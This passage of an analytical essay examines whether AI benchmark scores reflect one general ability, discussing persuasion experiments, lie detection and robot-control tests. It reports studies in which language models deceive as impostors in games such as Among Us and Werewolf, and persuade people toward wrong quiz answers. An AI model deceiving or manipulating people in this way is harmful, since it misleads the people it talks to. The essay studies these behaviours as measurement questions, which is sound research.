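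Neither study controls for both size and date. Kearns doesn't adjust for date, and Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of 39 models, since many developers keep them secret. A model's date and size each partly reflect the resources behind it, so adjusting for only one leaves part of the other's effect.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explains 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

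Four models are too few to support this conclusion, and Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few. By a rough calculation, if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is unremarkable. Newer models also score closer to the maximum on these benchmarks, so the real differences between their scores are smaller and noise matters more.

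A comparison with slightly more data shows the same pattern. On five benchmarks, the first component's share of variance falls from 92% among seven models in the earlier period to 77% among seven models released between April and September 2024. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models in each group, that difference is well within sampling error for any single pair of tests. Specialisation is a plausible explanation, but the data would look much the same if the later models were closer together in overall strength.

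Adding a test can also change which models are analyzed. In Krakauer's data, adding MMLU-Pro, which has a near-zero correlation with the coding test HumanEval, to the five-test battery lowers HumanEval's weight on the first component from 0.45 to 0.20 and the component's share of the variance from 90% to 62%. These drops could be coverage bias, with the extra test exposing a separate skill, but they could also come from the change in models, because only nine models have all six scores, compared with 19 for the original five tests. Repeating the five-test analysis on those nine models would show how much of the drop comes from the new test.

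### Abilities that all models share or lack

The ADeLe Team points out that even a perfect set of tests would miss an ability that most models of a generation share, or that most lack. The factors can therefore change between generations even if the tests stay the same. Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population, partly because developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

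Learning from experience may be an ability of this kind. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. While no model clearly learns from practice, scores on a test of that ability will differ almost entirely because of noise. Once some models can do it, the test might support a new factor, but it would load on the existing factor if the largest models all acquired the ability at about the same time.

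This problem is easier to see in raw scores than in factor loadings, because raw scores still show that every model did badly. Adding human test-takers can also help, as it did in the four-axis version of the ECI, because people differ from models in ways that models don't differ from one another.

Language models can be "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others, and still have only one to three underlying capabilities. If every model is good at exams and poor at learning from practice, each has a jagged profile, but the models may still differ from one another along only one dimension. The ADeLe Team, by contrast, considers the two claims inconsistent.

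### Unequal preparation for the tests

Developers also affect the correlations by choosing what to train their models on. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argued that one model family may look better than another only because it was trained on more material like the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, evened out this preparation. They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on practice material for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 copies in all. The first component's share rose from 70% in the original models to 86% in the trained copies, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Rankings became more alike for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts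 in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, using a method that needs almost no practice material.

Some of the apparent variety in models' skills therefore comes from uneven preparation. This weakens the expectation that a broader battery will reveal many separate abilities. A new test might have a low loading because some developers had trained for that kind of task and others hadn't, even if every model's capacity to learn the task were proportional to its general strength. The resulting differences in performance still matter to someone who wants to know what a model can do today. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this current performance from a model's potential after training, and the 86% figure refers to potential.

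The 86% also may not apply to other kinds of skill. The benchmarks are text-based and mostly multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded six on which the extra training had odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. This exclusion favours tasks that models can learn quickly. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their positions on the first component follow the amount of computing used in their original training. As in the invented example, a range that wide can produce a dominant factor by itself.

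### One ability or many investments

Developer effort also separates the two worlds Greg Burnham described for Epoch AI, a "deep" one with a single underlying ability and a "contingent" one with many separately developed skills.

The latent factor in a factor model can stand for either an AI model's underlying ability or its developer's budget. If every developer divides its budget in the same way between coding, mathematics and office work, and each skill depends only on the money spent on it, then better-funded developers will have models that are better at all three. The scores will correlate, and a single factor will describe them well, even though a breakthrough in one skill would do nothing for the others.

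AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. For current models, Burnham considers developers' heavy investment in training data for particular industries stronger evidence of the contingent world than the "Claudiness" component, but notes that such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

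Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the deep reading, at least for small models and short text tasks. If preparation for particular tests had produced the correlations, giving every model the same preparation should have weakened them, but they became stronger. This result isn't decisive, because a short round of extra training can't cancel out all the earlier differences in developers' spending, and a model trained with more computing power has usually also seen more text on every subject.

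The two explanations make different predictions about a skill that the benchmarks leave out, such as negotiation. If the common factor reflects a deep general ability, a stronger model should negotiate better even without being trained to, so a negotiation test should have a high loading. If the factor instead reflects developers' choices, the loading depends on whether they have worked on the skill. They may improve it along with everything else if customers want it, even without a public benchmark. Otherwise, it could stay flat while scores on the usual benchmarks climb. Skill at deception could even fall, since developers may train models not to deceive people.

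Extrapolating to skills that the batteries leave out would be particularly unreliable in the contingent world. Many of these skills lack benchmarks because they are hard to grade. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying a task and receiving a score, also depends on grading. The missing skills may therefore often be the most expensive for developers to train.

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models haven't seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make unusual skills look more separate than they are. Testing models of widely different sizes would help, because under the contingent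 reading, scores on a skill that no developer had worked on should stay flat as size increases. If scores rose with size, that would favour the deep reading, but the analyst would still need to compare models of similar size to find out whether the general dimension predicts which is better at the new skill.

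## Persuasion, lie detection and play against opponents

To compare models of similar strength on an omitted skill, researchers need scores for that skill from many models. Persuasion comes closest, with several large experiments that each cover six to 24 models. Researchers have also compared models at detecting lies and at playing games against opponents, but those results are harder to combine with ordinary benchmark scores.

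### Persuading people

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a claim before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The model's score is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, usually in percentage points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To test whether larger models persuade better, they compared 17 underlying models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok-3. The computing power used to train them spans more than four orders of magnitude.

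Each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The slope was 1.83 points among the open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among models with their developers' own training, it was significantly shallower at 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) and may be zero or slightly negative. Such models fill the leaderboards, but their developers trained them in different ways, which could hide an effect of scale.

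Among the top models, later training mattered more than scale. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version. By the study's estimates, Grok-3 used about 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o. The overall slope would give Grok-3 an advantage of about 1.7 points, but it scored 9.05, 2.7 points behind the newer GPT-4o.

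Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful technique added 2.32 points to the open models' scores, about as much as the open models' slope predicts for an 18-fold increase in computing power. It brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to the level of the older GPT-4o. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which tested written texts on 835 participants in the US. Training on persuasive arguments raised another 8-billion-parameter model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations, whereas texts from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral text.

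Such easy gains fit the "contingent" world, in which a skill improves when someone works on it. A general ability may also help, since the larger open models were more persuasive than the smaller ones even though all had the same conversational training.

However, part of that advantage may come from basic skills. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 25,982 people read messages from 24 models. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do that, extra size makes its written messages only slightly more persuasive. Any correlation with other benchmarks across all 24 models could therefore come mostly from the smallest ones.

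### Why a link with scale is not a loading

A factor loading would measure how strongly persuasion correlates with the factor the other tests share. The slope in the 2025 experiments shows only that persuasion rises with computing power, as scores on most benchmarks do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logarithm of computing power correlates at 0.7 with persuasion and at 0.8 with the general factor. If nothing else linked persuasion and the general factor, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. But their correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99, depending on how the two are related among models with the same computing power. At 0.13, if two models had the same computing power, the one with the higher general factor score would always be the worse persuader.

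Even with ordinary benchmark scores for the same models, 17 models would be barely enough to estimate the loading, because a correlation of 0.5 in a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.79.

A comparison of newer models provides limited evidence, but no factor loading. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people. The models argued about immigration or the minimum wage, and the score was the increase in the share of people who took the model's side. In the second of two experiments, run in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, which suggests that a model's persuasiveness carries over across topics.

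Persuasiveness doesn't simply follow exam results. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models, even though it had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. With only four models, though, one developer's choices about tone or length could account for the whole pattern.

### Whether persuasion is one skill

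Chen and colleagues told each model either just to persuade or to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the model's side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first in one column and last in the other, and the rank correlation between the columns is −0.4. That figure is unreliable because there are only four models and the standard errors run from about 2 to 5 points. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the second instruction in the earlier experiment, so the effect on OpenAI's models is probably real. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, the same instruction raised persuasion by 27% on average.

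The main problem here is that a test can give repeatable scores under one set of instructions and rank the models differently under another. An analyst who added only one of the two resulting columns of scores to a matrix could get quite a different loading from one who added the other. Sampling error from the limited number of participants is a smaller problem. On the minimum wage, each model's estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the four estimates range from 10.7 to 16.7. Sampling error would account for roughly a third of the variance between them, which implies a reliability of about 0.7. This figure is rough, since it comes from four models, but it is far higher than the 0.2 assumed earlier for a hypothetical persuasion test.

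The choice of outcome also matters when measuring persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares different versions of a persuasive conversation and reports a correlation of only 0.05 between their effect on support for a petition and their effect on signing it. But the reported p-value implies only about 15 versions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and noise in both measures would also pull the correlation towards zero. The result is a good reason to measure both outcomes, but weak evidence that they depend on separate skills.

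The rules of the conversation also affect the score. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set six frontier models against human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The models beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for them. After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the models to writing messages as short as the debaters' own, and at the same speed.

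The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect across 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Doing well on this test therefore depends in large part on producing relevant claims quickly. Knowledge benchmarks measure a similar ability. On Thomson's account, tests correlate because they draw on the same small abilities, so this form of persuasion should have a positive loading. However, Chen and colleagues found no association between how heavily a conversation relied on sources and numbers and how much it changed the person's opinion.

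Typed arguments between strangers are also the kind of persuasion that most resembles existing benchmarks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results may not extend to face-to-face conversation or to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. An analyst who found a high loading for their test would therefore learn little about the persuasion lobbyists do.

Lasting persuasion is even harder to score. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. If the average over all the models is that uncertain, the differences between individual models will be mostly noise. A practical test would therefore measure opinions right after the conversation, even if the effect a year later matters more.

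Researchers can also test persuasion on questions with correct answers instead of political opinions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner argued for a right or a wrong answer. Human partners earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human partners. Claude's advantage was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one.

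Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's faded over the ten questions, a difference that a test with one question per person would miss. Liu and colleagues tested only one other model, DeepSeek v3, so their results show that models can persuade but not whether more capable models are more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers a wider range of topics instead, with experiments on people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, finance and health. Scores from several domains would help to separate general persuasive skill from knowledge of one subject.

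### Persuading other models

A language model can replace the human participant, which makes it cheap to test a hundred models. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models of different strengths try to change the stance of one fixed listener, a small Llama model. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the listener's stance more. But after reinforcement learning on this task, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters performed comparably to large models. Both general strength and specific training raised the score, which resembles the pattern in people.

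The two tests are similar but not interchangeable. Cheng and You had 45 people check the listener's changes of mind, which mostly looked reasonable to them. This is evidence that the listener behaves plausibly, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with people's judgments.

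The choice of listener can also determine whether a test finds any difference between persuaders. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 has a strong positive effect on Gemma 4-31B in one set-up (+0.67) and a negative effect in another (−0.30). In the second set-up, every persuader's estimated effect on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini is exactly zero. The persuaders would differ if Gemma were the listener, but if an analyst used only Sonnet 4.6 or only GPT-5.4 Mini, they would all get the same score and the column would drop out of the analysis.

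A test of how well models persuade other models would therefore be a useful addition to a battery, as long as it is labelled as such. Even if it loaded highly on the general factor, the analyst would still need to show that its scores predict how well the same models persuade people.

### Detecting lies in text

Lie-detection tests are much more like ordinary benchmarks. The model reads a statement and decides whether the writer or speaker was lying, and the researcher compares the answer with a label. Chance accuracy is 50% if half the statements are lies.

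*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested lie detection in four models, ranging from Llama 3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models judged 700 statements from five published collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Their average accuracy was 54.6%. People get about 54% right, according to a 2006 review cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). When the models also had access to research on seven theories of deception, their accuracy was 54.5%.

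Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for statements they did or didn't believe. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct. Language models performed close to chance at identifying the deceptive arguments. They tended to label nearly every argument truthful, and this bias persisted as the models got larger.

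Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, covered a much wider range of methods, combining results for 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. They estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they estimated 78.7% for large language models and 79.9% for simpler statistical methods. They suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, because methods that rely on people coding the statements by hand reach the same range.

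The gap between 74.4% and 54.6% doesn't show that older classifiers judge honesty better than Claude, because most of them learned from labelled examples, often from the same collection as the test. A classifier trained this way can learn, for example, how the fake hotel reviews in that collection differ from the real ones. Only about a quarter of the classifiers that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were tested on data from a separate collection, and those had lower accuracy.

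### A separate skill or too little signal

These results could mean that lie detection is a separate skill. Models have become far better at mathematics and coding without becoming much better at spotting lies, so a lie detection test would have a low loading, and a battery without one would miss a real dimension of ability.

The other explanation is that a short text often contains too little information for anyone to tell whether the writer is lying. In that case, the low scores reflect the test, and greater skill would not raise them much. Velutharambath and colleagues favour this explanation. The verbal cues that earlier research had linked to lying, such as vague language and fewer first-person pronouns, had almost no correlation with deception in their texts. In other collections of texts, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but they were not the same cues in each collection.

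Markowitz and Levine's experiment suggests the same thing. The models judged between 32% and 88% of the statements to be true, depending on which theory they consulted, but their accuracy barely changed. One would expect this if the statements contained little information that the theories could use to tell truth from lies.

A more capable model can be better at detecting lies when the signal is stronger. *Caught in the Act* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on honest and deceptive arguments written by other language models. GPT-4o was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate in most cases. Markowitz and Levine also mention earlier research in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on transcripts from real trials, but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and people's opinions of their friends. The trial result needs some caution because the labels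 come partly from verdicts, which a model could predict without detecting lies.

Research on people also supports the second reading. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 247 samples of people judging strangers. After they corrected for measurement error, the standard deviation of people's ability to detect lies was below one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others. If lie detection were an ordinary skill that some people have and others lack, one would expect a much wider spread in ability.

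A spread that narrow would make the skill almost undetectable in a factor analysis. Suppose that models' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of one point. With 700 statements, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test's reliability would be only 0.22, and attenuation would lower its correlations with every other test. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 10,000 statements. It is impractical to have people judge that many, but models could do it if enough statements with trustworthy labels were available. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12% of the research reports they reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

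Too little signal seems the better explanation for results on isolated statements by strangers, but it doesn't tell us how well models could do with more information. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the best ways to catch a liar, and that these tests allow neither. A better test would let the model ask questions and check the answers against documents. It would probably depend much more on reasoning and memory, so it could have a high loading even if the standard test has almost none.

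### Games with hidden roles

Social deduction games let players ask questions and compare accounts. A few players have a secret role and try to avoid exposure, while the majority try to identify them and vote them out. Every player is a language model, so the games are cheap to run, and opponents can respond to what a model does.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games based on the video game of the same name. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, with models randomly assigned to the roles. Each model got separate Elo ratings for deception (its results as an impostor) and detection (its results as a crewmate).

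An impostor's expected chance of winning depends on its own rating, R_i, and the crewmates' average rating, R_c:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's predicted chance of winning. An impostor rated 1700 is predicted to win 76% of the time against crewmates with an average rating of 1500. A win adds about 8 points and a loss takes away about 24, because a loss is less likely.

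Models trained with reinforcement learning to solve tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no better than those of smaller and older models. If this pattern holds more widely, deception scores would probably load heavily on the general factor and detection scores only weakly, although both come from the same game.

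The design may exaggerate the difference. A model is one of two impostors but one of five crewmates, so it has less influence on the result as a crewmate. If a team's strength were the average of its members' strengths, the same improvement in one model's play would help a team of impostors two and a half times as much as a team of crewmates. Each model plays more games as a crewmate (about 570, compared with 230 as an impostor), which reduces the noise, but not by enough to make up for the smaller influence.

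The detection rating also reflects skills other than detection. Crewmates can win by finishing a set of tasks without finding the impostors, and impostors win if time runs out. Finishing tasks efficiently therefore raises a crewmate's detection rating, and an impostor may win because its opponents were slow.

Results from other games also suggest that models are poor at finding hidden opponents, but they provide less evidence about differences between models. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify two werewolves. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, with no winner in the rest. The other players were on average more suspicious of the doctor, an honest role, than of the werewolves. *WOLF* did not compare models, so its results can't fill a column of a score matrix.

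*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. A second model read the transcripts and tried to name the two hidden players. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. The paper concludes that GPT-4o deceives better than people do, but the difference is smaller than its standard error. The GPT-4o games also contained roughly 30,000 words each, compared with about 430 in the human games, so the second model faced a very different task in each set.

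It is unclear which ability a win measures in any of these games. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses games of Werewolf in Chinese, notes that earlier research on deception suggests what to measure but doesn't validate those measures for deception by language models. One could check whether models' deception ratings in Among Us predict their ratings in Werewolf. If the two ratings hardly correlated, they would mostly reflect knowledge of each game's rules and tactics.

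### Scores that depend on the opponents

A model that answers 60% of the questions on an ordinary benchmark correctly keeps that score when a stronger model is released, but its results in a game depend on the other players. An impostor that wins 76% of its games against crewmates with an average rating of 1500 would win only half against crewmates averaging 1700, even if its own ability stayed the same.

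The Elo formula corrects for this within one tournament. If every model in a score matrix had played in the same tournament, the ratings could be included as a column like any other. Their zero point is arbitrary, but standardising the column removes its effect.

Few models would have done so. The 18 models in the Among Us tournament were popular ones from April 2025. A 2026 model rated 1600 in a different tournament isn't necessarily better than one of these 18 rated 1550. To put the ratings on the same scale, the organisers would need some models to play in both tournaments and be equally good against both sets of opponents.

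A single rating also can't represent cyclic results. Suppose model A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If all three play one another equally often, each wins half its games and they all get the same rating. The column then has no variance, although each pair of models differs clearly.

Now suppose that B is a popular model, and A and C each play two-thirds of their games against copies of it and the rest against each other. A wins 57% of its games and C wins 43%, so A gets the higher rating, even though C usually beats it. A different mix of opponents could reverse their order. The ranking used in the factor analysis would then depend on which models took part, much as the factors depend on which tests are in the battery.

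Tournament scores also make the rows of the matrix depend on each other, because one model's gain comes from other models' losses. Factor analysis normally treats each model's scores as independent. Adding several near-copies of a strong model can shift the other models' results, and the number of rows would then overstate how much independent information the matrix contains, as with the modified copies on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

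Playing every model against the same fixed opponents avoids many of these difficulties. Each model's win rate is then an ordinary score that later releases can't change, and testing a new model doesn't require replaying old games. Cheng and You's persuasion test does this with one fixed listener. The opponents have to be varied enough that a model can't do well by exploiting one opponent's habits, and good enough that the strongest models don't win every game. As models improve, the organisers will eventually have to replace the opponents and retest the older models.

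## Physical manipulation

Handling objects doesn't require an opponent, so unlike a game rating, a robot's score stays the same when a stronger model comes out. Physical manipulation is hard to include in a factor analysis because most systems with scores on robot tests have no scores on text benchmarks, and most systems with text scores have never controlled a robot.

### Robot models without text scores

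Many robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, highlights RT-2, which Google made in 2023 by training a language model to generate robot actions directly. A VLA may therefore be built from a language model, but its developers want to know whether it can fold a shirt rather than answer graduate-level science questions. As a result, its row in a score matrix is blank in every text column.

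An analyst can't compute a correlation between two tests unless some models have taken both. Suppose that three text tests correlate with one another at 0.7 among language models, that three robot tests do the same among robot models, and that no model has taken both kinds of test. If every text test has the same correlation, c, with every robot test, c could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. Two of the eigenvalues depend on c and equal 2.4 + 3c and 2.4 − 3c, so the first component captures 40% of the variance if c is 0 and 80% if c is 0.8. Testing another hundred models on only one kind of test would not narrow the range for c. Estimating the missing scores wouldn't help either, because no model has scores on both kinds of test to base the estimates on.

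The analyst could assign each VLA the text scores of its underlying language model, but VLAs built on the same model would then get identical text scores, however different their robot training. A better solution is to have general language models control robots, since those models already have text scores.

### Language models at the controls

*Butter-Bench* (2025), an early attempt by Andon Labs, tested how well language models could direct a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as delivering butter. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The robot had no arm, so the test measured navigation and planning but not manipulation.

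The tests have since become much more physical. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it writes, and then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7.

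In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis also ranks these three models on its mostly text-based index and reports their scores on its test with a real robot arm.

| Model | Place on text index | Simulated humanoid | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 57.5 (2nd) | 75 (3rd) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd | 71.0 (1st) | 79 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3rd of these three | 53.7 (3rd) | 78 (2nd) |

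The rank correlation with the text index is 0.5 for the humanoid and −0.5 for the arm. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so both correlations are weak evidence of a relationship. Astra's lead on the humanoid is too large to be luck, but the gap between Fable and Sol could be.

RoboColiseum, another simulation, tested four slightly older models with the same control software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis (2026) had the four models in the same order on its text index, at 58, 57, 55 and 50, although the headline calls Claude's win an upset. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so this is decent evidence of a positive correlation, though the top two were nearly tied on both tests.

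Playground, a company that offers robot evaluations, covers more models in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several robot benchmarks into one rating for both language models and dedicated robot models. For the 21 language models, the rank correlation between this rating and average performance on 13 coding benchmarks is 0.81, about as high as the mean correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in Zhu's data. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and even 0.6 would be a substantial correlation.

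This is the best evidence so far that robot control would load on the general factor, but it has two weaknesses. These models control robots by writing code, so robot control and coding overlap by design. An average over 13 benchmarks also contains less noise than a single benchmark, which raises its correlation with other measures.

### Tasks that every model passes or fails

A robot test can contain less information than its number of tasks suggests. In Artificial Analysis' simulation, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package in every attempt, and none got any laundry into the washing machine, so success rates on those two tasks can't separate the models. Loading the dishwasher barely separates them either, with five successes in 90 attempts. Partial credit may recover some differences, but the ranking depends mostly on the remaining seven tasks.

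Three of those seven require the model to work out an answer before moving anything. It has to find a checkmate and then move the chess piece, add a number on an abacus, or play a given melody on a toy piano. Under Thomson's account, such tasks would correlate fairly highly with text benchmarks because they share abilities. An analyst studying manual skill would do better to enter these tasks as a separate column from the pick-and-place tasks, where models grasp and carry objects.

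A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. Robots' Last Exam, which its organisers opened to the public in November 2026, uses tasks from real workplaces, such as making milk tea and coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). If the two strongest models score zero, weaker ones probably will too, and their scores will have no variance. The absence of these scores from a factor analysis would then not be evidence for or against manipulation being a separate skill.

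### How the control method changes the score

Even when a test is suitably difficult, its designers must decide what the model controls. The model could set the force on each joint, write a program that does so, or instruct a trained controller that handles the movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on simulated and real robots.

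In one set of tasks, a simulated arm had to do things like put a plate on a stove. When the language models chose each movement of the gripper themselves, they succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They did much better when supervising MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement for them to accept, adjust or replace, but every one of them still did worse than MolmoAct on its own.

The models' ranking changed along with their scores. Claude Mythos Preview was the best at moving the arm directly, but on the familiar tasks it was a worse supervisor than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the MolmoAct controller too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, Mythos Preview was the only model that solved a significant portion. Models therefore scored well partly by leaving MolmoAct alone on the familiar tasks, where it performed well, and recognizing when to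 override it on the new ones.

Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pinball game they invented so that no model could have seen it before. When models had to train their own controller by reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4 was the only one that consistently produced a competent player, though it had done relatively poorly with the other control methods.

A small tool can affect success rates more than the choice of model. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could place on the gripper's camera image to identify an object and measure its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Under direct control, the best and worst models were only 5.5 percentage points apart.

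A physical manipulation score measures a combination of language model, controller, tools and robot body, so it isn't a property of the model in the way that knowledge of chemistry is. A factor analysis could still use the score if every model had the same set-up, but the loading would apply only to that set-up. I would expect the loading to be higher when a trained controller moves the robot, because the language model then mostly reads instructions, interprets images and plans. Such a test could load highly on the general factor because it doesn't test the model on the hardest physical part.

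It leaves out timing, among other things. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models in the study managed one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models were thinking, so their direct-control results don't reflect this delay. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that without such a pause, GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second and kept going for only five seconds. With robot arms, it chose where the gripper should go and left the joint angles to ordinary software.

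### What specialised robots can do

Dedicated systems are ahead in commercial use, mostly on narrow tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for Epoch AI, found that robots already delivered food and moved goods around warehouses. Warehouse picking worked more than 99% of the time, helped by stable surroundings that companies can design around the robot. Most other manipulation was still in the lab. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC, and in the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a person drove the screws.

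CATL, a battery manufacturer, has deployed humanoid robots that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because such cables twist and sag, which makes them hard for robots to handle. CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed, but its robots can reach the sockets more easily than they could in the cramped interior of a PC.

Specialised robots usually learn delicate tasks one at a time. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person operates the robot through the task hundreds of times and the developers train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, collected less than nine hours of such data for most of a set of difficult household challenges, and its robots succeeded about half the time. In one challenge, a robot turned a key in a lock, but Rivière and Denain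 found no demonstration that it could open a different lock.

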